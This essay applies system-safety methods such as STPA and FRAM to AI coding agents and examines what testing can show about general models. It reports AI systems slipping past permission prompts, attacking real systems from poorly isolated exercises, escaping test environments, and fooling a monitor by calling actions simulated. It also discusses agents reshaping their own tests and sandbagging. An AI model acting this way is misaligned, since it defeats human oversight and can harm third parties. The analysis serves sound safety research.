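| Software engineer | Stop the agent; instruct it by chat; change its permissions |
| AI coding agent | Write code; run shell commands |

One unsafe control action is the oversight team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. This can happen without anything breaking. The team may recognise the problem but have to wait for approval, or the warning may be sitting in a queue. In the public material that Carlucci and colleagues used, people review flagged work about 30 minutes after the agent finishes an interaction. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds could run 180 more in that time. Companies also use filters to block some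 risky actions automatically, which avoids the delay, but only for actions the filters detect.

Carlucci and colleagues also used STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which applies similar ideas to a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system. AI companies don't publish such a description, so the researchers compiled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They found about 50 points on which it was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, companies describe a power to pause or restrict a model but don't say who holds it.

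They do name an officer who can allow temporary deployment before a full audit. Carlucci and colleagues object that nobody has a matching power to reduce deployment, but their own list of controls includes the same officer's power to restrict deployment when making scaling decisions, which weakens the objection. They also accept that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly.

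The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), starts from ordinary work. Analysts describe each activity, how much it normally varies, and how that variation affects other activities. Carlucci and colleagues found, for example, a cycle in which the agent writes code, the engineer submits it, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads the enlarged codebase as background for its next task. Over months, the agent writes more and more of the tests and examples that people use to judge whether new code is normal. If the agent habitually treats a missing permission record as permission, its tests will probably expect that too, and a reviewer who compares new code with old will see nothing unusual.

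This can happen quite fast. If the agent rewrites a random 5% of the tests each month, it will have written 46% of them after a year and 84% after three years, although no single edit stands out.

Carlucci and colleagues state several limits. Other analysts might draw the boundaries differently and find other hazards. Public documents describe how companies intend to work, whereas FRAM calls for watching how people actually work. A language model proposed about 250 ways the unsafe commands could arise, and a second instance grouped them into about 30 types, so the results are candidates for a company to check, not a complete list. FRAM assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which excludes an agent that deliberately works against its controls.

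They report that STPA needed little adaptation, which is encouraging, but they applied it to three controllers with seven commands. An agent that can add controllers or commands is a harder case.

### Testing the five requirements

The number of controllers in a diagram depends on how much detail analysts include. Carlucci and colleagues used three for STPA and 15 for STECA, where they separated the monitors, filters and reviewers. Either diagram can be useful, but if an agent later starts another agent, the existing diagram won't include it. Analysts can draw one box labelled "any agent", which works for harm that a single agent could do, such as deleting a database. It is less helpful for harm that depends on how agents interact, such as two agents approving each other's code.

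Barrett and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting their account of loss of control to one simple loop in which people control a process that contains an AI. They leave out systems that have several AI agents, improve themselves or have no single controller.

A broad list of an agent's commands is easy to complete but not very informative. "Write code" and "run shell commands" include almost everything a coding agent does, such as installing a tool or editing a test. One unsafe control action in the study is that the agent "executes shell commands that exceed scope of assigned task", but an analyst still has to think of the specific dangerous commands.

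The study's table also has no entries under "stopped too soon or applied too long" for any of the seven commands, even though a shell command can start a program that keeps running after the task is over. Carlucci and colleagues mention such programs elsewhere, as a reason why stopping the agent might not work. Listing "start a background program" as a separate command would have made the blank cell look suspicious, but there is no obvious point at which to stop adding detail.

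Feedback is unreliable if the agent can influence it. An engineer learns about the agent's work partly from the explanation the agent provides with its code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation first will tend to check that the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Their sources also acknowledge that companies know of ways to evade monitoring and have not fully fixed them.

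The process model is difficult in two ways. People can have false beliefs about the agent, such as underestimating its abilities, as Barrett and colleagues point out. These beliefs can become outdated as soon as the company installs a new model but keeps monitors tuned for the old one. The agent's own beliefs are even harder to describe because they are somewhere in the numbers of a neural network, where nobody can read them directly like the variables in a reactor's program.

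In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) had this problem with a simulated drone that learned to fly by trial and error. They replaced the control diagram with the phases of the drone's mission, such as avoiding obstacles and landing, and looked for causes by experiment. The drone flew round an obstacle successfully every time in still air, 95% of the time in a 4.5 m/s wind and 55% of the time at 9 m/s. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s.

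That conclusion seems too generous. They made only 20 flights in still air, and by the 3/n rule, 20 successes only support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 15%. The drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, which their analysis lists as a hazard. They acknowledge that their tests may miss rare cases. Their approach relies on the drone having one mission with known phases, whereas a coding agent's next task could be almost anything.

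Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, expanded the diagram instead, adding the stages of a model's development and the layers inside its network. These additions could help analysts trace a hazard to its origin in the training data, but they also give analysts more to keep up to date if the agent works on the training software.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the control structure stays the same. Human organisations change too, and STPA analysts cope with managers who hire staff and rewrite rules. Barrett and colleagues note this similarity but add that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. An agent could change its own tools several times a day, whereas a company might reorganise its safety department once a year.

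### Treating the change as a command

Analysts could treat "change the control structure" as one of the agent's commands and analyze it like any other. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, take a similar approach to systems that alter their own settings or structure while running. They divide such a system into a part that does the work and a part that manages it, so that each change is a command from the managing part.

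Diemert and Weber give the example of an unmanned underwater vehicle with a manager that chooses its speed and sensor settings. If the stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, the manager may pick a speed at which the sensors record bad data. Diemert and Weber found 45 unsafe control actions for this vehicle, and an analysis of the working part alone would probably have missed most of them.

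The approach is easiest when the system chooses from a fixed set of configurations that engineers have already shown to be safe. It is much harder when nobody has defined the options in advance, as with the underwater vehicle or an agent that can write any program. The system then has to check each new configuration at runtime, and analysts have to ask whether the system would switch to a fail-safe configuration in time.

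For a coding agent, editing the tests is unsafe if the edited tests would let harmful code through. To judge that, an analyst has to examine how the system would work after the edit, including any further edits the agent could then make. With ten possible changes at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five changes. Analysts could add a higher controller to approve the changes, but if the agent can also change that controller, they need another one above it, and so on.

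A proof by induction can end this regress. Suppose the company wants the oversight team always to be able to stop every agent within a minute. If the original structure has this property and every permitted change preserves it, then every later structure has it too, and nobody has to list the structures. But something has to check each change and reject any that would break the property. Treating changes as commands therefore works only if the agent cannot alter this checker.

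Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe another way in which a regress might end. They built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and then had it analyse itself. The analysis recommends rules for the tool's own operation, such as logging every call to a model. If C is the current set of rules and Φ(C) is the set that a new self-analysis recommends, then

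next set of rules = C ∪ Φ(C)

and the process stops when Φ(C) adds nothing to C. Tetteh and colleagues call this a fixed point. They say that they observed one in their experiments but have not proved that the process must reach it.

A fixed point is weak evidence that the rules are complete. A tool that found no hazards would recommend no rules and reach a fixed point immediately. In these experiments, the researchers' software searched the analysis for eight rules about running the tool. All eight were already in the instructions that the tool received, so the analysis could not have added to those instructions, however good or bad it was. Runs without any instructions are more informative. In one, a pair of weaker models still raised six of the eight issues, although the average over three such runs was 4.7. This suggests that self-analysis can find real problems, but not that it has found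 them all when it stops.

### Repeating the analysis after every change

Engineers often review a system again when someone modifies it. Barrett and colleagues recommend such reviews and regular audits because controls tend to degrade while nothing seems to be going wrong. These reviews may be too slow for an agent that can change its own controls. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) report in *From Silos to Systems* that three analysts met every two weeks from February to August 2023 to work on two STPA analyses.

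Even a much faster analysis might not keep up with the agent's changes. Suppose an analysis takes six hours, and the agent changes its controls at random, once a day on average. The company will have a finished analysis of the current control structure about 78% of the time. If the agent changes its controls every ten minutes on average, the company will almost never have one.

Automation helps with some of the work of repeating the analysis. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes software that repeats a safety and security analysis as a system reconfigures itself. After a simple update, the software can skip the first two steps, but after a reconfiguration it must rerun every step because newly active components may bring new vulnerabilities.

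Tetteh and colleagues' tool could speed up STPA in a similar way. It creates a blank for each of the four categories for every command, so the language model can't silently skip a category. But the model also writes the list of commands, so it can still leave out a command. When five models analysed the same three systems, their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Results from a single model mostly varied much less, so a company that wants to know the effect of a change should use the same model before and after it.

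Even during a fast analysis, the agent could cause harm with a new tool, so the company has to make the agent wait until the analysis is finished. This again requires a block that the agent can't remove. The company also has to notice when something has changed. A new tool is easy to notice, but the gradual spread of agent-written tests is not, because no single edit would prompt a new analysis. Reviews at fixed intervals would help, as would a limit on the share of tests that the agent may write.

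### Forbidding the change

The remaining option is to prevent the agent from changing its controls and to analyse the system on the assumption that it can't. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals details of the appointment in its email to colleagues.

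Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to derive two rules for an AI agent. An email must not contain anything that is private to people other than its recipient, and the agent must email everyone attending an event straight after changing it. They modelled the agent in Alloy, a language for checking logical designs, and searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search found no leaks with the rules enforced, though it quickly found some without them.

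In their design, separate software inspects every tool call before it runs, so the protection doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. They had not yet built that software, and the result holds only for the three tools and only if the labels are correct. An appointment wrongly marked as public could still end up in an email. Strict rules can also conflict. They mention the cautious option of blocking all email after the agent has listed the calendar's events, but an agent that has to read the calendar to find a clash could then never send the required notices.

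They left out general-purpose agents because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for them. A company that wants an agent to write all kinds of software can't restrict it to three tools, but it can still protect part of the system. For instance, it could prevent the agent from altering the stop command, the monitor, the permission system and a set of independently written tests, while letting it change everything else. Analysts would then apply STPA to the protected part and treat whatever the agent builds as an unpredictable process. They might be able to claim that the oversight team can stop the agent within a minute, provided the agent can't alter those four things. The claim would not cover harm the agent does during that minute.

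An STPA analysis that assumes a barrier works needs separate evidence that it does. Carlucci and colleagues cite incidents that Anthropic documented, in which a model got past permission prompts by simulating keystrokes and edited a running server program. The analysis won't reveal flaws in a barrier it assumes works, so the company also has to test the barrier against a model that is trying to get through.

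People can also make the forbidden change on the agent's behalf. The calendar agent can't give itself a new tool, but it can email a busy administrator, who might agree to give it wider access. An engineer might copy the coding agent's suggestion into the monitor. Analysts should therefore include these people as controllers, with "grant access" and "edit the monitor" among their commands.

For some systems, designers may find nothing they can reliably keep out of the agent's reach. Barrett and colleagues think modelling the controls could still be worthwhile, because it might show the designers that the system is uncontrollable and that they should not build it.

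## What can be claimed for open-ended AI behaviour

A general-purpose AI model has no operational design domain (ODD) to start from, because people keep finding new uses for it. That makes it hard to say what a test of the model should cover.

### Giving a general model a boundary

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that without an operational design domain, evaluating the risks of general models is "intractable" because they have too many applications. Reviewing a model's design doesn't help much either, since the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf points to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

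Khlaaf proposes writing an ODD for each intended use and assessing the risks of each use separately. The ODD would state the field of application, the system's users and the other people it affects, how they interact with it, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake.

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a general model to answer customers' questions about opening hours, stock and repeat prescriptions. Its engineers can write down that the customers are adults typing in English and that the model can't see medical records. They can then identify and test for hazards, such as the model telling someone to collect a medicine the shop doesn't have. This approach works about as well as it does for a recruitment tool built on a general model.

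The hard part is keeping the system inside its boundary. Operators can keep a driverless shuttle off the road when it snows, because they can check the weather. The pharmacy's customers can type anything, and sooner or later a parent will ask how much paracetamol to give a baby. To refuse, the software has to recognise that the question is outside the ODD, which is a language task it can get wrong.

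A description of the boundary also depends on its writers' understanding of how conditions vary and what the system's limits are, as Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* Engineers use the description to plan data collection, testing and deployment, so if it leaves out worried parents, all three probably will too.

Khlaaf's reply also moves the work from the company that trains the model to the firms that deploy it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that these roles overlap, that firms adapt each other's models, and that there is no standard way to list who depends on whom. Many harms appear only after somebody has built the model into a product, while the developer usually assesses the model early. And for a public chatbot, the intended use is close to everything. Its developer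 can still make four kinds of claim:

- We tested a named list of risks.
- The model produces harmful output less often than a stated rate.
- The model lacks an ability that the harm requires.
- The deployment limits the harm that any behaviour could cause.

### Testing a named list of risks

A developer can usually show that it tested for the risks on its list, but it is harder to defend the choice of risks. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what models can do, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons or automating AI research, and on tendencies such as deliberately underperforming in tests. The frameworks cover the tools and access a model gets in deployment less systematically. If a model passes a test for deception in a chat window, the developer learns little about how the same model would behave with an email account.

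Published taxonomies of AI risks help a team find risks that others have already thought of. But Ziosi and colleagues repeat a warning from Koessler and Schuett that taxonomies can give "a misleading sense of completeness" when no empirical data support them. Databases of AI incidents supply some data, but many rely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent incidents that attracted publicity. Ziosi and colleagues describe identifying unknown risks that existing techniques capture poorly as an open problem.

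The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tries to deal with this by requiring companies to search for risks as well as assess a fixed list. Companies that sign it commit to assessing four named risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also commit to compiling other risks the models could pose, using information such as past incidents and near misses, and to deciding which are systemic. A regulator can check whether a company followed this process, but checking whether the resulting list is complete would run into the same problem as the kettle without a cord.

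Gaikwad describes one way such lists go wrong, the "threat-model coverage gap" between the population a threat model was written for and the population that uses the system. A similar gap arose in medicine when the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Data on doses and side effects came mostly from men, so even a trial with sound results for the men in it could give doctors little warning about risks to women.

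To test the idea on AI, Gaikwad gave a small open model 75 harmful requests in English and machine translations of them into five other languages. An automated judge found no unsafe responses in English and 35 among the 375 translations. The difference is probably real, but less certain than the statistics imply, because the 375 translations come from the same 75 requests and no native speaker checked the labels.

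The experiment is also evidence of a narrower problem than the one Gaikwad describes. The list of harms was the same in every language, but the English test left language out of its list of conditions. Once somebody adds it, automated tools can search it thoroughly. The experiment doesn't test Gaikwad's larger argument, which is about harms missing from the list of harms.

Even when a risk is on the list, a system may pass the test for it by luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and similar questions, the average fell to 85.8%.

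Much of that fall is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. A developer who counts a type of question as covered after one correct answer is relying on the 97% figure. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a team that tested only text would have missed most of them. These were not safety tests, and the researchers chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so the percentages don't apply to dangerous requests.

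The claim "we tested these risks" covers only the risks on a developer's list. To conclude from it that the model is safe, the developer has to assume that the list omits no serious risk and that the tested prompts are representative of other prompts of the same type. One serious harm from outside the list would make that conclusion false, even though the claim about the list would still be true.

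### Putting a limit on the harm rate

A harm rate seems to avoid the problem of listing, because testers can count any harmful output whatever its cause. Kaur calculates what a clean result, meaning a test with no harmful outputs, can establish about it. In this calculation, an assessor is choosing between two possible harm rates, one of them half the other. If the rates are p and p/2, then n clean prompts multiply the odds in favour of the higher rate by

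[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

The table gives the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds towards the lower rate by a given factor:

| Rates compared | Twofold shift | Tenfold shift | Hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

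An assessor who considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should be about 91% confident in the lower rate after 458 clean prompts. This is useful evidence, and a small team could run the test. Evidence is much weaker when the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean result on all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, would raise the assessor's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only 56%.

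The shift in the odds that an assessor needs depends on the stakes. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts with even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator needs a hundredfold shift.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. A clean result on that many can double the odds in favour of the lower rate only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. At that rate, a model that receives 100 million requests of the relevant kind would give about 1,400 harmful responses. That may be tolerable for some harms, but for others a single response could cause a catastrophe. Kaur doesn't claim to know which categories of harm are this rare, since nobody has measured most of them.

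Kaur also claims, surprisingly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a choice between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence for the lower rate as a single failure does. Both results favour the lower rate because the assessor expects about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%, so even one failure is fewer than expected. This doesn't imply that a developer can set a clean test against a known failure and call the model safe.

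All these figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent. Test writers often produce many versions of one request, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the others. Suppose 500 prompts consist of 20 requests in 25 versions each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between responses to the same request. By the usual approximation, which Kaur gives, they carry about as much information as

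500 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 147

independent prompts. A clean result would then limit the harm rate to about 2% instead of 0.6%.

Developers also have to say what they counted. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual responses, though, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones, which could be from four to 20 out of 1,640 (0.24% to 1.2%).

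Human or automated judges of the responses can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish sampling error from invalid measurement. More prompts reduce only sampling error. If an automated judge detects only half of all harmful responses, the upper limit on their true rate is twice the reported limit. If it never detects subtly wrong doses of medicine, a test that finds no harmful responses sets no limit on how often those errors occur.

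The rate also applies only to the prompts in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The requests may still be good tests, because they may resemble what attackers type, but there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A clean result implies nothing about real use unless the developer also argues for a link between the test and real use. As with weak attackers, one such link would be a limit on how much more common any request is in real use than in the test.

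Developers can get earlier warning of rare harmful behaviour by estimating the chance that a prompt leads to a harmful answer. They can do this even if they never see such an answer, because a language model chooses its words by probability. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest such chance in a set of prompts rises predictably as the set grows. They used this trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Their forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones.

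A limit on the harm rate is a probability claim, so it can cover harms that nobody imagined, provided the judge recognises them as harmful when they occur. New uses, determined attackers or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test can each make the claim false without changing any test result.

### Showing that the model lacks the ability

Developers often argue that their model isn't capable of causing the rarest and worst harms. If a harm requires an ability the model doesn't have, no prompt, however unusual, will make the model cause it. This is a completeness claim about one harm, and it covers every route that depends on the missing ability, including routes nobody has thought of.

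Ziosi and colleagues object that companies use such abilities as a stand-in for risk. American aviation rules limit how often a catastrophic failure may happen, whereas most AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do and add safeguards once it passes them. Having an ability shows that a harm is possible, but not how likely or serious it is. The objection is fair, but it matters less for a model far below the thresholds, because there is no need to estimate the probability of a harm the model can't cause.

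It is hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because testers may give it less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than its users will. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Testers who make ten attempts have a 60% chance of seeing no success, while someone who makes 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

Kaur recommends a positive control, which is the same test run on a model known to have the ability. Suppose a team of experts draws out that model's ability in 90% of its campaigns. If three independent campaigns all fail on the new model, an assessor who started at even odds should put the chance that it has the ability at about 0.1%. If the team succeeds with the control only 30% of the time, the same three failures leave that chance at about 26%. Kaur says laboratories routinely build models suitable for this comparison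 but almost never report the success rate.

The campaigns must be separate for this to work. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one campaign. Three campaigns by the same expert using the same approach may all fail for the same reason. If the new model deliberately does badly when it recognises a test, the control makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

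An inability claim can also become false after the test if somebody gives the model a better tool, trains it further or combines it with another model. People also add their own abilities, so a model that can't complete a ten-step task may be able to supply the one step that a skilled person doesn't know. The developer should therefore state whose abilities the claim includes, which tools the model had, and the date of the last test.

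### Limiting what the deployment can cause

A developer that can't show what a model will do, or what it can't do, may still be able to limit the consequences. Suppose the pharmacy's model can only choose from 200 answers that a pharmacist has approved. It may pick the wrong one, but it can't invent a dose, and the pharmacist can assess the worst that could happen if each answer went to the wrong person. This restriction removes most of what makes the model useful, but it also supports a completeness claim, because it covers all the model's behaviours without anyone having to list or predict them.

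Looser limits keep an agent more useful. A company could let a purchasing agent spend up to £500 a day, which limits the direct loss from that agent whatever it buys. But if the company runs 10,000 copies, the combined limit is £5 million a day. One misleading web page could trigger the same flaw in all of them, so the company should not assume that only a few will fail at once. The limit also covers only spending, so an agent that stays within it can still order something dangerous or send an insulting message to a supplier.

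These arguments depend on the limits being real. In the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, everyone had assumed that the exercises were isolated from the internet, but they were not. An outside partner had built the exercises, in which Claude models had to break into a simulated target, and in seven test runs the models went on to attack real systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards, as is normal for such tests, so the tests created a hazard that ordinary customers would not have faced.

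The test designers were presumably thinking about what the exercise would reveal about the model. Anthropic's own checks before release also missed the problem. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one, and says other gaps probably remain.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. This supports using such limits, and shows that telling a model it is offline does not count as one. Other incidents that summer involved different weaknesses. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports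 that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access before the model took unauthorised actions. An assessor therefore needs to know whether a barrier exists, whether it withstands the model, and what the developers have deliberately left open.

A second layer of protection helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Anthropic later tested whether one of its monitors, which reviews a model's work after the event, would have flagged the most serious incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen catch these incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them after the first incidents were discovered,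 so their success is weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of incident.

Even finding a known problem in existing records can be difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. Because that search looked for signs of internet access, it is good evidence about those transcripts, but it would not necessarily have found a different kind of harm.

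### Whether such claims are worth making

Critics can argue that these claims do more harm than good. A reader who sees a long list of tested risks may conclude that the model is safe in general, and a company can publish whichever claims it finds easiest to support. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Without those numbers, readers can't work out how much evidence of safety a test provides when it finds no harmful outputs.

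Comparisons with older models can also mislead because small increases in risk compound. Ziosi and colleagues report that some companies judge a model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original model, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

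These are good reasons to distrust a summary such as "extensive testing found no serious risks", but weaker reasons to abandon the claims, which can be useful if developers match them to the harm. Rude replies are common and do limited damage, so testing a few hundred prompts can provide real evidence about them. If the harm is help with a biological weapon, even one case in 100,000 could be far too many, and a developer would do better to show that the model lacks the ability or that the deployment blocks its use. Specific claims also help people recognise when to check again. If a developer has written that its agent can't reach the internet, an engineer who is about to connect it knows which part of the safety case will stop being true.

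Kaur proposes that when a category of harm may be too rare for any feasible number of prompts to rule out, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it is relying on. This rule would remove much of the temptation to overstate. If the developer is relying on the model lacking an ability, the evidence would include how often the same test detected that ability in a model that has it. If it is relying on a barrier, the evidence would include who last tried to get past it and what tools they had.
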